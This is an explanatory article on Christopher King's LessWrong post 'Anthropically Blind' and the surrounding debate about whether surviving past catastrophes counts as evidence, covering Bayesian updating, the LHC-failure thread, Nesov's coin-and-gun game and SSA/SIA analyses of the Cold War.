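# Christopher King's "Anthropically Blind" and the case against the anthropic shadow

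## The idea that survivors cannot learn from survival, before 2023

The anthropic shadow is the set of past catastrophes that would have left nobody to observe them. The term also covers the inferences people draw from this blind spot, chiefly that humanity's long survival is no evidence of how safe it has been. In *Anthropically Blind*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Christopher King (2023) argues that people who reason this way should stop by their own standards, because if they had to choose in advance how to form beliefs after surviving a danger, they would choose to treat survival as ordinary evidence.

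This matters because there is little other evidence. Someone estimating the chance that a nuclear war or a pandemic will end civilisation has theory, some near misses (events that could have led to catastrophe but did not), and the fact that civilisation has not ended yet. In King's view, that fact is evidence, and estimates should come down a little because humanity got through the Cold War. If the anthropic shadow is real, survival should not affect the estimate, or may even be a reason for alarm.

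The term "anthropic shadow" sometimes refers to the fact that some very large disasters cannot appear in the historical record, because nobody has experienced their own extinction. Stuart Armstrong defines it this way in *Caught in the glare of two anthropic shadows*. King accepts this fact, and the dispute is over what follows from it.

### How evidence changes a probability

Most of the argument uses Bayesian updating. In *How Many LHC Failures Is Too Many?*, Yudkowsky (2008) borrows an exercise from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, which is to decide how many times a coin must come up heads before you believe somebody has rigged it.

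If you start out thinking there is a one in a thousand chance that the coin has two heads, that is your prior. The coin then lands heads ten times in a row. A two-headed coin was certain to do that, and a fair coin had one chance in 1,024. Multiplying each hypothesis's prior by the probability it gave to this result yields 0.001 for the two-headed coin and about 0.00098 for the fair one. Rescaling the two numbers so that they sum to one gives a posterior of just over 50% for the two-headed coin. You can also work out your prior from the number of heads you would want before reaching even odds. Someone who would want twenty must have started near one in a million.

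Evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more probable under one than under the other.

### Three conclusions from one blind spot

The no-evidence claim is that we can learn nothing from our survival about how dangerous the past was. Its best-known source is *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), which the physicist Tegmark and the philosopher Bostrom wrote after public worry that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. They argued that nearly four billion years of life on Earth does not show that planet-killing events are very rare, because observers can only ever find that their own species has survived so far. Their example was vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. They said our survival does not even seem to rule out that vacuum decay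 sterilises a typical neighbourhood of the cosmos every 10,000 years and that Earth has been extremely lucky.

That is a very strong claim. In their own model, if catastrophes come on average every τ years, the chance of surviving for a time *t* is e^(−t/τ). For four billion years at one catastrophe per 10,000 years, the chance is e^(−400,000), or one in a number with more than 170,000 digits. Ordinary updating would multiply the prior probability of such frequent catastrophes by that factor, making it negligible.

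Tegmark and Bostrom bounded the danger using evidence that our own survival could not have filtered. The other planets of the solar system have not turned into black holes, and we would still be here to notice if one had. That test does not work for vacuum decay, which reaches its victims without warning, so they used the date of Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If sterilising events were frequent, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed earlier. From this they derived a limit of about one such event per billion years, at 99.9% confidence.

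The informal version of the claim that survival is no evidence uses the Cold War as its example. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* argues against a version in which nuclear war could have killed everyone in 99% of possible worlds, and you would still have been born in one of the others.

The correction claim is milder. It grants that the record holds information, and adds that the record runs low: observed frequencies of deadly events need scaling up to get the true rate. Milan Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, set out the basic model, and Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, developed it and supplied the name. Let *P* be the prior probability that a catastrophe struck in some stretch of the past, and *Q* the chance that humanity survives one. Given that people exist now, the probability that the catastrophe happened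 is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ),

which is never more than *P*. Survivors come disproportionately from histories in which nothing happened. Ćirković and his co-authors took the ratio of the two probabilities as a measure of overconfidence, 5.5 in their worked example, a reading that Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, has since disputed.

Ćirković and colleagues meant this for hazards whose frequency scientists estimate mainly from evidence on Earth, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. Geologists will never find a crater from a 100-kilometre object that hit the Earth within the last million years, but the absence of such a crater does not show that these objects are rare. The bias shrinks when the evidence comes from elsewhere, as with supernovae that astronomers see in other galaxies. But their ratio grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero, and they concluded that estimates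 based on history deserve no confidence for events certain to extinguish humanity. At that extreme, the correction claim becomes the no-evidence claim. The *Anthropic shadow* topic page on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, defines the term by the correction claim, whereas King targets the kind of inference in Yudkowsky's post.

The hidden-danger claim goes furthest. It treats a run of lucky escapes, or of machines that break down before anyone can use them, as evidence that we would have died otherwise.

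### How many failures of a collider?

In September 2008 a mechanical failure damaged the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator near Geneva, and stopped it for what was then expected to be two months. Some people had feared that its collisions would produce a black hole or something else that would consume the planet. Commenters online explained the breakdown by saying that if the machine had worked, nobody would be around to discuss it. Yudkowsky, who did not take the danger seriously, asked his readers whether it would take ten, twenty or fifty failures before they considered that explanation.

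A commenter, Z. M. Davis, answered with a calculation that started with odds of a billion to one against the LHC being deadly. Davis assumed that a safe LHC would have a one-in-five chance of failing on each attempt, since it is delicate equipment. If the LHC is deadly, the probability of observing a failure is close to one, because nobody would survive to observe it working. Each failure therefore multiplies the odds of deadliness by five. Twelve failures bring the odds to about one to four. Thirteen bring them to 1.2 to one, at which point Davis would believe the LHC was a planet-killer.

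Anders Sandberg, later a co-author of the 2010 paper, made a similar calculation that allowed for sabotage and got about 30 clear and unrelated mishaps. One commenter gave sabotage more weight, arguing that a secret group bent on stopping the LHC was more likely than the doomsday physics, so repeated failures would point to the group. James Miller made the same argument for a simple design flaw. These are good objections to the number thirteen, but they don't challenge the underlying logic.

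A commenter named simon went after the logic. Let *W* be "the LHC would destroy the Earth if it worked", *F* "it fails" and *S* "we survive". Failure guarantees survival, at least as far as the collider is concerned, so once you know *F*, learning *S* adds nothing:

P(W | F, S) = P(W | F) = P(F | W) P(W) / P(F).

*P(F | W)* is the chance that a deadly collider fails, before taking our survival into account. Magnets and wiring do not become less reliable because the collisions would be lethal. If the chance of failure is the same whether or not the collider is deadly, *P(F | W)* equals *P(F)*, the two cancel, and the probability of *W* does not change. Davis's calculation instead uses *P(F | W, S)*, the chance of failure given that the collider is deadly *and* we survived, which is 100%.

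The mistake is easier to see if we count worlds. Suppose there are five deadly worlds for every five billion safe ones, the odds Davis started from, and that one collider in five fails in each kind of world.

| | The LHC fails | The LHC works |
|---|---|---|
| Deadly if it works | 1 world | 4 worlds, nobody left |
| Safe if it works | 1 billion worlds | 4 billion worlds |

Someone who sees a failure is in the left-hand column, where the odds against danger are still a billion to one. Two steps lead to this result. First, survival removes the four destroyed worlds and leaves one deadly world against five billion safe ones, which raises the odds against danger fivefold. Davis counted only the second step, in which the failure multiplies the odds of danger by five and returns them to where they began.

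Yudkowsky saw that this was the crux. He replied that he took the probability of *W* given survival to be the same as the probability of *W*, on the principle that nobody should be surprised to find themselves alive. This is the no-evidence claim, and the hidden-danger claim depends on it. If survival is not evidence that the machine is safe, then every breakdown is evidence that it is dangerous. When asked where the principle came from, Yudkowsky named the Self-Sampling Assumption without the Self-Indication Assumption (two rules for reasoning from one's own existence), and added that he knew it was wrong but had nothing better. The economist Robin Hanson, who had at first thought it straightforward to calculate how strongly the malfunctions supported the anthropic explanation, read the thread and came to agree with simon.

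Benja Fallenstein, who argued the same side, offered a version without physics. Guards hold 10,000 prisoners and every morning take away nine-tenths of those who remain, chosen at random. Some prisoners believe that the guards free the people they take, and others believe that the guards shoot them. After the fourth morning, one prisoner is left. That prisoner has reason to be astonished, but being left was equally improbable under both theories, so it is not evidence for either. Another participant, Allan Crossman, was not sure about this, at least for someone who already believes in many worlds.

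The reply would not hold, simon noted, if some unknown law of physics made the collider both prone to failure and deadly. Failures would then be evidence, in proportion to the strength of the link between failure and deadliness. Nobody in the thread argued for such a law.

Yudkowsky had also asked whether, if the collider failed 100 times, it would make sense to keep it ready and fire it only after nuclear terrorism or an economic crash, so that any survivors would find themselves in a world where neither had happened. Vladimir Nesov compared the plan to shooting yourself in the head when somebody steps on your foot.

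### Nesov's coin and gun

Vladimir Nesov's *No Anthropic Evidence* later turned the dispute into a game in which the player has to act. Someone tosses a coin out of the player's sight and loads a gun if it lands tails. In each round, the player may quit or toss a coin of their own. If the player's coin lands heads, nothing happens. If it lands tails, the player is shot if the gun is loaded and goes free if it isn't. A player who quits has a 75% chance of being shot, regardless of how the hidden coin landed. The problem is whether a player who has tossed 1,000 heads in a row should quit.

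Many people feel that they should. A thousand heads in a row looks like what a survivor would see if a single tails were fatal. If the gun is loaded, continuing to play means almost certain death eventually, and 75% is better than that.

The probabilities do not support the feeling. In the first round, with the hidden coin written first, the four equally likely outcomes are HH, HT, TH and TT. Seeing heads leaves HH and TH, one with an empty gun and one with a loaded gun, still equally likely. Each further head halves both probabilities again. After 1,000 heads, each hypothesis has ½ × 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of the original probability, which rescales to one half. Playing on therefore carries at most a 50% chance of death, against 75% for quitting, so the player should keep tossing.

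The answer depends on what the player knows. One commenter pointed out that a player who learned only that they had survived 1,000 tosses, without seeing how the coins fell, should be nearly certain that the gun was empty, because survival was guaranteed with an empty gun but required 1,000 straight heads with a loaded one. Seeing that every toss came up heads would exactly cancel this evidence. Nesov's general lesson was that survivors can detect the possibility of dying only if it affects the probability of what they actually see. A loaded gun would be detectable, for example, if it somehow biased the player's coin.

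The comments included two serious attempts to rescue the case for quitting. One relied on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. It supposed that the hidden coin fell the same way in every branch and that only the player's own tosses split the world. After two tosses with a loaded gun, the only surviving copies of the player have seen two heads. With an empty gun, all the copies are alive and one in four has seen two heads. A randomly chosen survivor is therefore four times as likely to have seen two heads if the gun is loaded, which puts the chance that it is loaded at four-fifths. But this calculation repeats Yudkowsky's principle and leaves out the probability of surviving, because it gives the two cases equal weight after three-quarters of the copies in the loaded case have died.

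The other attempt kept the probabilities the same and changed what the player wants. A player who cares about all their copies might care more about saving a few when hardly any are left than about losing a few when nearly all are safe. Such a player could reasonably quit while still believing the probability that the gun is loaded is one half.

### Disasters that never coincide

Stuart Armstrong's *Anthropic signature* (2014) proposes looking for the shadow in historical data. Armstrong imagines that civilisation can end in only one way, through a large pandemic that strikes during a large recession, when governments are too weak to respond. If pandemics and recessions are otherwise unrelated, survivors would see small ones occurring independently. They would also see large ones of each kind, but never together. A relationship that is absent among small events and negative among large ones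 might then be the trace of a disaster that "missed us".

A commenter worked out the smallest case, in which a pandemic and a recession each independently have an even chance of happening in some period, and are fatal only in combination. Survivors have seen neither disaster, only the pandemic, or only the recession, each with probability one-third, so the correlation between the two disasters among survivors is −0.5. Statisticians call this effect Berkson's paradox, in which excluding some combinations of values from a data set makes unrelated quantities look negatively correlated.

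So survivors should expect this pattern if the combination kills, but it does not follow that finding the pattern is evidence that it does, for the reason simon gave about the collider. In the commenter's example, a period without the double disaster has a probability of three in four, whether the double disaster would end civilisation or only cause great misery. Survivors who find the gap in their records learn that the two disasters did not coincide, but nothing about what would have happened if they had. King later made the same point against Armstrong's proposal.

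The data would be a problem in any case, because large pandemics and large recessions are so rare that a few chance gaps could be mistaken for a real pattern. One reader observed that if they were common enough to measure properly, the fatal combination might happen soon. Participants in the thread also acknowledged that pandemics and recessions were almost certainly the wrong pair and were only an illustration. Another reader suggested adding war as something that makes an epidemic worse. The obvious example was 1918, when influenza arrived during a world war and killed more people than the fighting did.

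## King's argument in "Anthropically Blind"

Nesov's player should keep tossing, however alarming a thousand heads may feel, but that conclusion covers only one game with one set of stakes. In *Anthropically blind*, King tries to show that the same holds for every danger. His central claim is that the anthropic shadow is reflectively inconsistent, meaning that people who used it to decide how to reason would decide to abandon it.

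King asks the shadow's defenders to agree that people should maximise expected utility (the value of each outcome weighted by its probability), and that ordinary probabilities apply before a danger arrives, when nobody has survived anything yet. This is much less than asking them to accept that survival is obviously evidence, which would only restate the disagreement.

### The undeath proof

Suppose that, before a possible catastrophe, you are choosing a policy for your future self, which is a plan for what to believe and do in each situation that might arise. You die in some of the futures you are planning for.

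Now imagine what King calls anthropic undeath, where the only change is that you go on existing in every future where you would have died, but can only "do nothing" from then on. Each outcome keeps the utility it had before, including whatever is bad about dying.

A ghost that cannot act has the same effect on the world as a dead person. King calls this the "ghosts are as good as gone" principle. So every policy has the same physical results in both stories, with the same probabilities and utilities, and the best policy in one is also the best in the other. In the undeath story, you never stop existing, so no outcome is hidden from you and there is no shadow to allow for. The best policy there treats what you see as ordinary evidence. That policy is also best in the real story, so a mortal should not allow for a shadow either.

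King thought the proof could be made mathematical but had not done it. The main step is short. Suppose you are deciding in advance what to do if you observe *O*. Your decision matters only in cases where you do observe *O*, so you want the action *a* with the largest value of

Σ P(H) × P(O | H) × U(a, H),

where the sum runs over the hypotheses *H*, and *U(a, H)* is the utility you expect from *a* if *H* is true and you have seen *O*. The weights *P(H) × P(O | H)* are the products that Bayesian updating calculates before rescaling. If you can only see *O* by surviving, the chance of surviving is already part of *P(O | H)*. A planner who leaves it out is using the wrong weights.

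### The deadly coin

King's worked example is a coin with one side marked "zero" and the other marked "one". It either always lands zero or is fair, and you give each possibility a 50% chance. Before each flip, you state a probability *p* that it will land one. If the result is *x*, you receive 1000(1 − (p − x)²) units of utility, which King suggests picturing as cookies for your friend Timmy. If the coin lands one, you die and the game ends, but Timmy keeps the cookies. The formula is a proper scoring rule, meaning you get the best expected score by stating the probability you believe.

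Suppose the coin has landed zero seven times. If the no-evidence claim is right, you have learned nothing, because any living player must have seen only zeros. Each hypothesis still has a probability of 50%, and the chance of a one is ½ × ½ = ¼.

Bayesian updating gives a different answer. A coin that always lands zero was certain to produce seven zeros, while a fair coin had a 1 in 128 chance of doing so. The posterior probability that the coin is fair is therefore 1/129, and the chance of a one is half that, 1/258.

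To see which forecast you should have planned to give, go back to the start of the game. There is a ½ chance that the coin always lands zero, in which case you are certain to reach the eighth flip and it will be another zero. There is a ½ × 1/128 = 1/256 chance that the coin is fair and you reach the eighth flip, which is then equally likely to be zero or one. Your expected score from the eighth forecast is

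1000 × [½(1 − p²) + (1/256)(1 − ½p² − ½(1 − p)²)].

The derivative of the expression in square brackets is (1 − 258p)/256, which is zero at p = 1/258, the Bayesian forecast. The expected score is about 502.0 with that forecast and about 471.4 with ¼, so planning to use the shadow loses about 30 units on this flip alone. Both scores are far below 1,000 because you have an almost 50% chance of dying before the eighth flip.

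The same calculation for other flips shows how the cost grows.

| Zeros seen so far | Forecast using the shadow | Bayesian forecast | Expected loss from using the shadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/18 | 21.3 |
| 7 | 1/4 | 1/258 | 30.5 |

Someone who believes in the shadow can predict this loss. Before the first flip they have not survived anything, so they agree that a fair coin produces seven zeros only once in 128 games, and they would write 1/258 into the plan. After seven zeros they would replace it with ¼, although the plan already covered that outcome.

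The example depends on the cookies for Timmy because they give the player a stake in what happens after death. One commenter contrasted being glad that Timmy got the cookies, even if you are dead, with not caring about Timmy once you can't see him. But a player who cared only about cookies delivered in their own lifetime would not forecast ¼ either. Those cookies would arrive only when the coin landed zero, so the player's best forecast would always be no chance of a one. For players who say they only want to stay alive and don't care about accurate forecasts, King points to Nesov's game, where survival is the only stake and the best policy is still to ignore the anthropic shadow.

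### Angels and fedoras

King uses the coin to answer the no-evidence claim. He also rejects a separate argument for the hidden-danger claim, which is that a huge number of collider accidents would convince anyone that the machine was deadly, so a few accidents must be at least slight evidence. King argues that even a huge number should not convince you of that.

King thinks of ideal reasoning as an approximation to Solomonoff induction, a theoretical form of Bayesian updating that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express and gives simpler ones higher priors. The shadow is not one of these hypotheses, because it is a rule for updating rather than a description of a possible world. But some of the hypotheses do describe worlds in which something keeps saving you, which King calls an anthropic angel. It could be Superman sabotaging the LHC because he thinks it is dangerous,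 or something outside the universe that rewinds events when disaster strikes. In later comments, King gave the more ordinary example of car engineers. Even if you have never crashed, you can infer that a crash would damage you less than other parts of the car, because the engineers cared more about saving you.

Ordinary updating can make an angel believable. Suppose you start by giving one a one-in-a-trillion chance of existing, and then escape forty dangers that each had a 50% chance of killing you. The angel is now about as likely as luck, and it would probably save you the forty-first time. King would therefore not protest against a deadly collider that kept breaking down, because he would have no reason to expect the breakdowns to stop. You might still be cautious in case the angel fails one day, but each rescue should make you trust it more. Someone who believes the hidden-danger claim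 instead becomes more afraid with each rescue.

King also gives an example that doesn't involve death. Suppose you are forgetful, but strange coincidences keep preventing you from losing your lucky fedora. While you are wearing it, you can't observe situations in which you have lost it. You wouldn't conclude from this "fedora shadow" that the hat is in great danger, and after enough coincidences you would conclude that something is protecting it.

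How far to trust an angel depends on what it is. A commenter on *Anthropically blind* imagined that one cleaning company kept breaking things and caused all the LHC's accidents. You could then expect more accidents, but only until somebody replaced the company. The commenter suggested that the anthropic shadow would be supported if the accidents were varied and became more likely as the collider's energy rose, with birds dropping baguettes onto the machinery. King asked why the birds would be evidence that the LHC causes vacuum decay rather than evidence that it doesn't. King added that if the argument worked for vacuum decay, it would work equally well for harmless results, such as discovering the Higgs boson or permanently changing the colour of the sky.

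A more careful version of the challenge appears in the comments under Jessica Taylor's *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* (2023). In this version, you investigate each collider failure and find an innocent, unrelated cause. For example, somebody dropped a piano on the lead engineer, but the movers were from an ordinary moving company. Meanwhile, your physics calculations increasingly suggest that the collisions would create a black hole. The commenter thought that you should eventually take strange anthropic explanations seriously. The reply was that the failures and the black-hole theory together point to a universe that prevents catastrophes, so you need not worry. The calculations are the only evidence of danger here, and they would be just as alarming if the collider had never failed.

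Another of King's angels is quantum immortality, the idea that if many worlds exist, you will always find yourself in one where you survive. A commenter imagined spending an hour in a box with a radioactive atom that has a half-life of one minute and kills them if it decays. The chance of surviving is about one in 10¹⁸, yet the commenter would still believe in quantum mechanics afterwards. The reply was that physicists outside would have seen a result almost nine standard deviations from what they expected, enough to reject either the theory or the description of the experiment. Once out of the box, the survivor has the same evidence as the physicists and no good reason to disagree with them.

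King later described quantum immortality as an empirical hypothesis with a very low prior, not a consequence of many worlds. To show why, King invented "Quantum Fedoralessness", the theory that you only ever experience the outcomes in which a quantum coin fails to win you a fedora. This theory perfectly fits the life history of anyone who has never been given a fedora.

### Evidence that would change King's mind

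No "object-level" evidence, meaning evidence about the world itself, would persuade King that the shadow is real. That includes collider failures, nuclear close calls and strange anti-correlations. Observations can change the probabilities of hypotheses, but the shadow is a rule for making those changes, so observations cannot support it. Armstrong's example of pandemics and recessions would not persuade King either, although if large pandemics and large recessions never coincided and nothing else explained it, that would be evidence for an angel.

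King offers a test of the anthropic shadow. It would gain support if people who applied it to their personal risk of death, in car crashes for instance, consistently made better decisions than people who did not. This result would also have to lack a simpler explanation, such as the shadow happening to cancel out some other bias. King had never seen anyone apply the shadow this way except ironically, and strongly expected that anyone who tried would do worse.

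The test lets researchers count the drivers who die as well as those who survive, but its results would be hard to interpret. Someone who became more nervous after every narrow escape might drive more safely for an ordinary reason, since narrow escapes are often a sign of bad driving. Someone who learned nothing from twenty safe years might be overcautious and have few crashes while making poor decisions. King does not specify how to measure a better decision.

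### Whether a ghost can suffer

The undeath proof assumes that turning the dead into ghosts changes nothing of value. One commenter objected that a powerless ghost could still have experiences, so what you decide now would depend on whether you expected heaven, hell or purgatory. King replied that anthropic undeath begins, by definition, when experience ends, so if there is an afterlife, undeath starts after it.

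The commenter then asked how this differed from being dead. King answered that an agent, in the abstract, is a tree of decisions, and its death is the point where the tree ends. A reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns from rewards, "dies" in this sense when a training episode ends, even though its code and parameters still exist. Where the game ends is an arbitrary choice, because one can always describe another game with identical utilities in which the agent never dies.

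This is a good answer to the objection about experiences. The proof holds utilities fixed, so a ghost's suffering cannot count unless the real outcome already included it. The same commenter then raised a different challenge, a game of Russian roulette in which a player learns something from surviving but cannot use it.

### Caring about copies

The proof also doesn't specify what the agent values. A commenter under *No Anthropic Evidence* relied on this to defend quitting Nesov's game when the player's own tosses split the world but the hidden coin does not. A player who never quits has a 50% chance that no copies survive and a 50% chance that they all do. The commenter compared this with investing, where a 20% chance of losing $100 can be better than a 10% chance if the less likely loss happens only when you are already at your poorest.

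Suppose the player values survival by the logarithm of the fraction of copies that survive, so that losing half of the remaining copies is equally bad however many remain. Consider a plan to quit if the first toss lands heads. If the gun is loaded, half the copies die on the first toss and three-quarters of the rest die on quitting, which leaves one-eighth. If it is empty, five-eighths survive. On average three-eighths of the copies survive, compared with half for a player who never quits, so a player who only counts copies should keep going. But never quitting risks leaving no copies, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The logarithmic player should therefore quit after the first heads, which is also better than quitting at once or waiting for a second heads.

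Such a player acts as though heads were a warning, but is not reflectively inconsistent, because they chose the plan before the game began. The example therefore does not refute the undeath proof, but it limits what we can infer from the proof about behaviour. An agent with these values could act as though the anthropic shadow were real without making any mistake about probability.

King's defence is that people should value branches in proportion to their quantum-mechanical probability, which rules out the logarithm. King later conceded that without this assumption "some sort of Quantum Anthropic Shadow" might be true, though it would probably have "lots of wacky consequences". The loophole also requires real copies in other branches, so Nesov's answer still holds if there is one world and a single player who wants to live.

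### Dangers before one's own birth

The proof begins with someone making a plan before the danger, but nobody can make plans before they are born. This matters because *Anthropically Blind* gives the Cold War as an example of survival we can treat as normal evidence, and many of its readers were born too late to plan for most of that period.

The problem comes up in King's retelling of *The Hero With A Thousand Chances*, a short story by Yudkowsky. A world under attack by something called the Dust has repeatedly survived through absurd luck, and it summons a new hero for each fight. In King's version, the previous hero warned that this luck was a sign of coming failure. The new hero replies that if a coin lands heads a thousand times, you should check whether it has two heads, and decides that they must all be characters in a fantasy novel.

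A commenter pointed out that the hero was not there for the earlier fights. Suppose many distant worlds are fighting the Dust and each summons heroes at random. Only worlds that have survived can summon anyone, so a hero called to the 1,080th fight may be in a world that has been lucky so far, and could easily die in the next battle. The people who lived through the earlier fights have much better evidence that something is protecting them.

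King agreed that the hero and the locals should technically have different priors, but argued that even a newcomer should doubt the story of pure luck. Far more worlds would still be fighting because they had reached a sensible stalemate than because an incredible accident had saved them every time, since a stalemate requires fewer things to go right.

On the Cold War, King conceded that the reflective argument "technically" does not apply to events before one's birth. King extended it to those events with the Copernican principle, which assumes that one's own place and time are not special. A hypothesis in which the rules changed when one was born seems highly unnatural.

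Comparing people born before and after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gives another reason to accept King's conclusion. Someone born in 1940 could have chosen a policy before the crisis, unlike someone born in 1995. If they shared everything they knew, it would be odd for them to disagree about how dangerous the crisis was just because they were born in different years. This makes it plausible that later generations should count survival as evidence too, but it does not show that refusing to do so is reflectively inconsistent.

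In the comments under *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, King later tried to close the gap by choosing a policy from an objective standpoint outside any person's life. King's policy matters only in worlds that contain King, so worlds more likely to contain someone with King's experiences should count for more. Another commenter compared this to an existing rule, full non-indexical conditioning, and pointed to Armstrong's argument that the rule is itself reflectively inconsistent. King replied that it was "pretty broken then" and accepted that the objective standpoint was not enough on its own.

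King is similarly cautious about the doomsday argument, which infers from our place among the first humans that there will probably not be vastly more of them. King puts that early group at about 60 billion people. If each human has a probability *p* of being Christopher King, the chance that King appears among the first 60 billion is

1 − (1 − p)^60,000,000,000,

whether humanity ends soon or continues for trillions more births. On this calculation, being early is not evidence that the end is near. King had originally expected the post to refute the doomsday argument, but concluded that it only "vaguely argues against" it. Nobody could have chosen a policy before the universe began, and King saw no reason why an imagined King who existed before birth should have the same priors as the real one.

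## Rival models and replies in 2023

King's deadly coin kills with a single bad result, but most real catastrophes need several things to go wrong at once. A commenter on *Anthropically blind* argued that this difference changes the answer.

### Several coins

In the commenter's version there are N coins, and you die only if they all land on 1 in the same flip. Each coin is equally likely to be fair or to always land on 0. This is King's game when N is 1. With more coins, you might survive many flips and still have to conclude that the next has a one-in-four chance of killing you.

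Two coins can produce that number. Before the first flip, each coin has a ¼ chance of landing one, so the chance of death is 1/16. Suppose that over the next ten flips each coin lands one at least once, but they never do so together. Only a fair coin can land one, so you now know that both are fair, and your chance of dying on the eleventh flip is ¼, four times what it was at the start. Someone who survived the same ten flips blindfolded would put the chance that both coins are fair at under 2%, and the risk of dying on the next flip at about 0.5%.

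King accepted the numbers but did not think they had anything to do with the anthropic shadow. If the coins determine whether you find a diamond in a box instead of whether you die, ten flips without a diamond can still leave you with a one-in-four chance of finding one on the next. Nobody would call that a "diamond shadow". The alarming evidence came from seeing each coin land on one, and it would be the same whatever the coins controlled.

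The commenter's example came from a more practical worry about predicting wars and epidemics. Their sizes have a long upper tail, so a curve fitted to the moderate ones may predict some that would end the world. Because the record contains none that large, someone might be tempted to fit a thinner tail. A single coin can't represent this problem because it has no moderate outcomes to extrapolate from. King replied that the problem was maximum likelihood, which chooses the curve that makes the data most probable. He said this method can go wrong whether or not anyone dies, and that the remedy is Bayesian updating from a good prior.

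King and the commenter came to agree about a model with a hidden coin. The commenter said that we know roughly how damage grows with size for wars, diseases and asteroids, but that for the LHC or AI we don't know what scale would be fatal, if any. A hidden coin can represent that unknown. The commenter concluded that King's proof works in this case, and that you should update on each visible coin separately and draw no anthropic shadow conclusion about the hidden one, since you get no information about it.

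That last clause needs a qualification. Suppose there are two coins, a visible one known to be fair and a hidden one that is either fair or always lands zero. These are the probabilities for a single flip.

| | If the hidden coin is fair | If it always lands zero |
|---|---|---|
| Visible coin lands zero, you live | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Visible coin lands one, you live | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| You die | 1/4 | 0 |

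When the visible coin lands zero, you are safe whatever the hidden coin does, so surviving teaches you nothing about it. A collider that breaks down before anyone can use it is such a case. The visible coin landing one means that everything else has gone wrong. If you are still alive then, the hidden coin must have landed zero, which halves the odds that it is fair. After three such escapes, the chance that it is fair falls from one in two to one in nine.

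### The Cold War under two rules

All these players are alive before the first flip and can plan for it. King had admitted that people born after a danger cannot plan for it, so they need some rule for reasoning from their own existence. Jessica Taylor's *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* tests the shadow against the two best-known rules. Taylor had assumed that one of them would support the shadow in a universe with a single inhabited world, but found by calculation that it did not.

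Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if a possible universe were drawn according to its prior probability and you were then drawn at random from its observers. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds an initial step, in which you weight each possible universe's prior probability by its number of observers.

The doomsday argument shows the difference between SSA and SIA. Suppose a small universe with a billion humans in total and a large one with a trillion have equal prior probability, and you find that you are human number 45,639,104. Under SSA, you had a one-in-a-billion chance of being that person in the small universe and a one-in-a-trillion chance in the large one, so the odds are now 1,000 to 1 in favour of the small universe. Under SIA, you start with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the large universe because it has 1,000 times as many people. The two factors cancel,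 so each universe is 50% likely.

Taylor's Cold War example has one inhabited world, where the underlying nuclear risk is high or low and a cold war may or may not happen. This gives four types of world, each with a prior probability of ¼. A cold war causes extinction with probability 99% in a high-risk world and 10% in a low-risk one. A billion people live before the time of the cold war, and another billion live after it unless everyone has died. For simplicity, Taylor leaves out the people who live during that period.

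You find yourself alive after a cold war. Under SSA, your prior probability of high risk was 50%. Your observation rules out the worlds without a cold war and the worlds that ended. That leaves a high-risk world that survived, with weight ¼ × 1%, and a low-risk world that survived, with weight ¼ × 90%. Half the people in each world live after the war, so drawing an observer at random favours neither. The odds are 90 to 1 for low risk, so the probability of high risk falls to 1.1%.

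Under SIA, the worlds that end early count for half as much in the prior because they have half as many people. Most of them are high-risk worlds, so the prior probability of high risk is 43.6%. The same observation then rules out the same worlds and leaves the same two weights, so the odds are again 90 to 1. Survival changes your estimate less under SIA only because you were already more optimistic.

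If the no-evidence claim were right, the probability of high risk would not change at all, but it changes under both SSA and SIA. The agreement between the two rules doesn't depend on the particular percentages. According to Taylor, SSA and SIA can disagree only if the universes still possible after your observation have different populations. Here both remaining worlds have two billion people. Making the post-war population five billion would make no difference, since it would change equally in both.

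Taylor also relays an objection from Michael Vassar that does not depend on any anthropic rule. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, who would rebuild. If such wars were very likely, most people would live after at least one, and we should expect to find the remains of an earlier war.

### Many Earths with one risk level

Taylor challenged anyone who still believed in the shadow to state a rule precise enough to apply to other cases, and a commenter offered one. Suppose the universe contains a great many Earths that all go through a cold war, and the risk is either high on all of them or low on all of them, perhaps because it depends on human nature. Each Earth survives or perishes independently. Somebody is then alive after the war whether the risk is high or low, but the populations differ, so Taylor's condition no longer guarantees agreement.

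SSA also needs a reference class, the group of observers from which you treat yourself as randomly drawn. If the class is everyone who ever lives, then for every person born before the war, 0.01 are born after it in a high-risk universe and 0.9 in a low-risk one. The share of people who live after the war is therefore 0.01/1.01, or about 1%, if the risk is high, and 0.9/1.9, or about 47%, if it is low, which gives odds of about 48 to 1 for low risk. If the class is only people who live after the war, everyone in it has survived whichever hypothesis is true, so the odds are 1 to 1 and survival is again no evidence about the risk.

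| Odds for low risk after surviving | One Earth | Many Earths, one shared risk level |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | 90 to 1 | 90 to 1 |
| SSA, drawn from everyone | 90 to 1 | 48 to 1 |
| SSA, drawn from post-war people only | 90 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

The anthropic shadow requires both the many Earths and the narrow reference class. The narrow class has no effect on its own because, with one Earth, a high-risk universe usually has no post-war people for you to be, and SSA draws only from universes that contain someone in the class.

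The figure of 48 reflects the doomsday argument, although it looks like a weaker shadow. Under SSA, someone born before the war should already lean towards high risk, at odds of 1.9/1.01, or about 1.9 to 1, because a larger share of people live early in universes that end early. Survival then multiplies the odds for low risk by 90, as in Taylor's single world, which gives 48.

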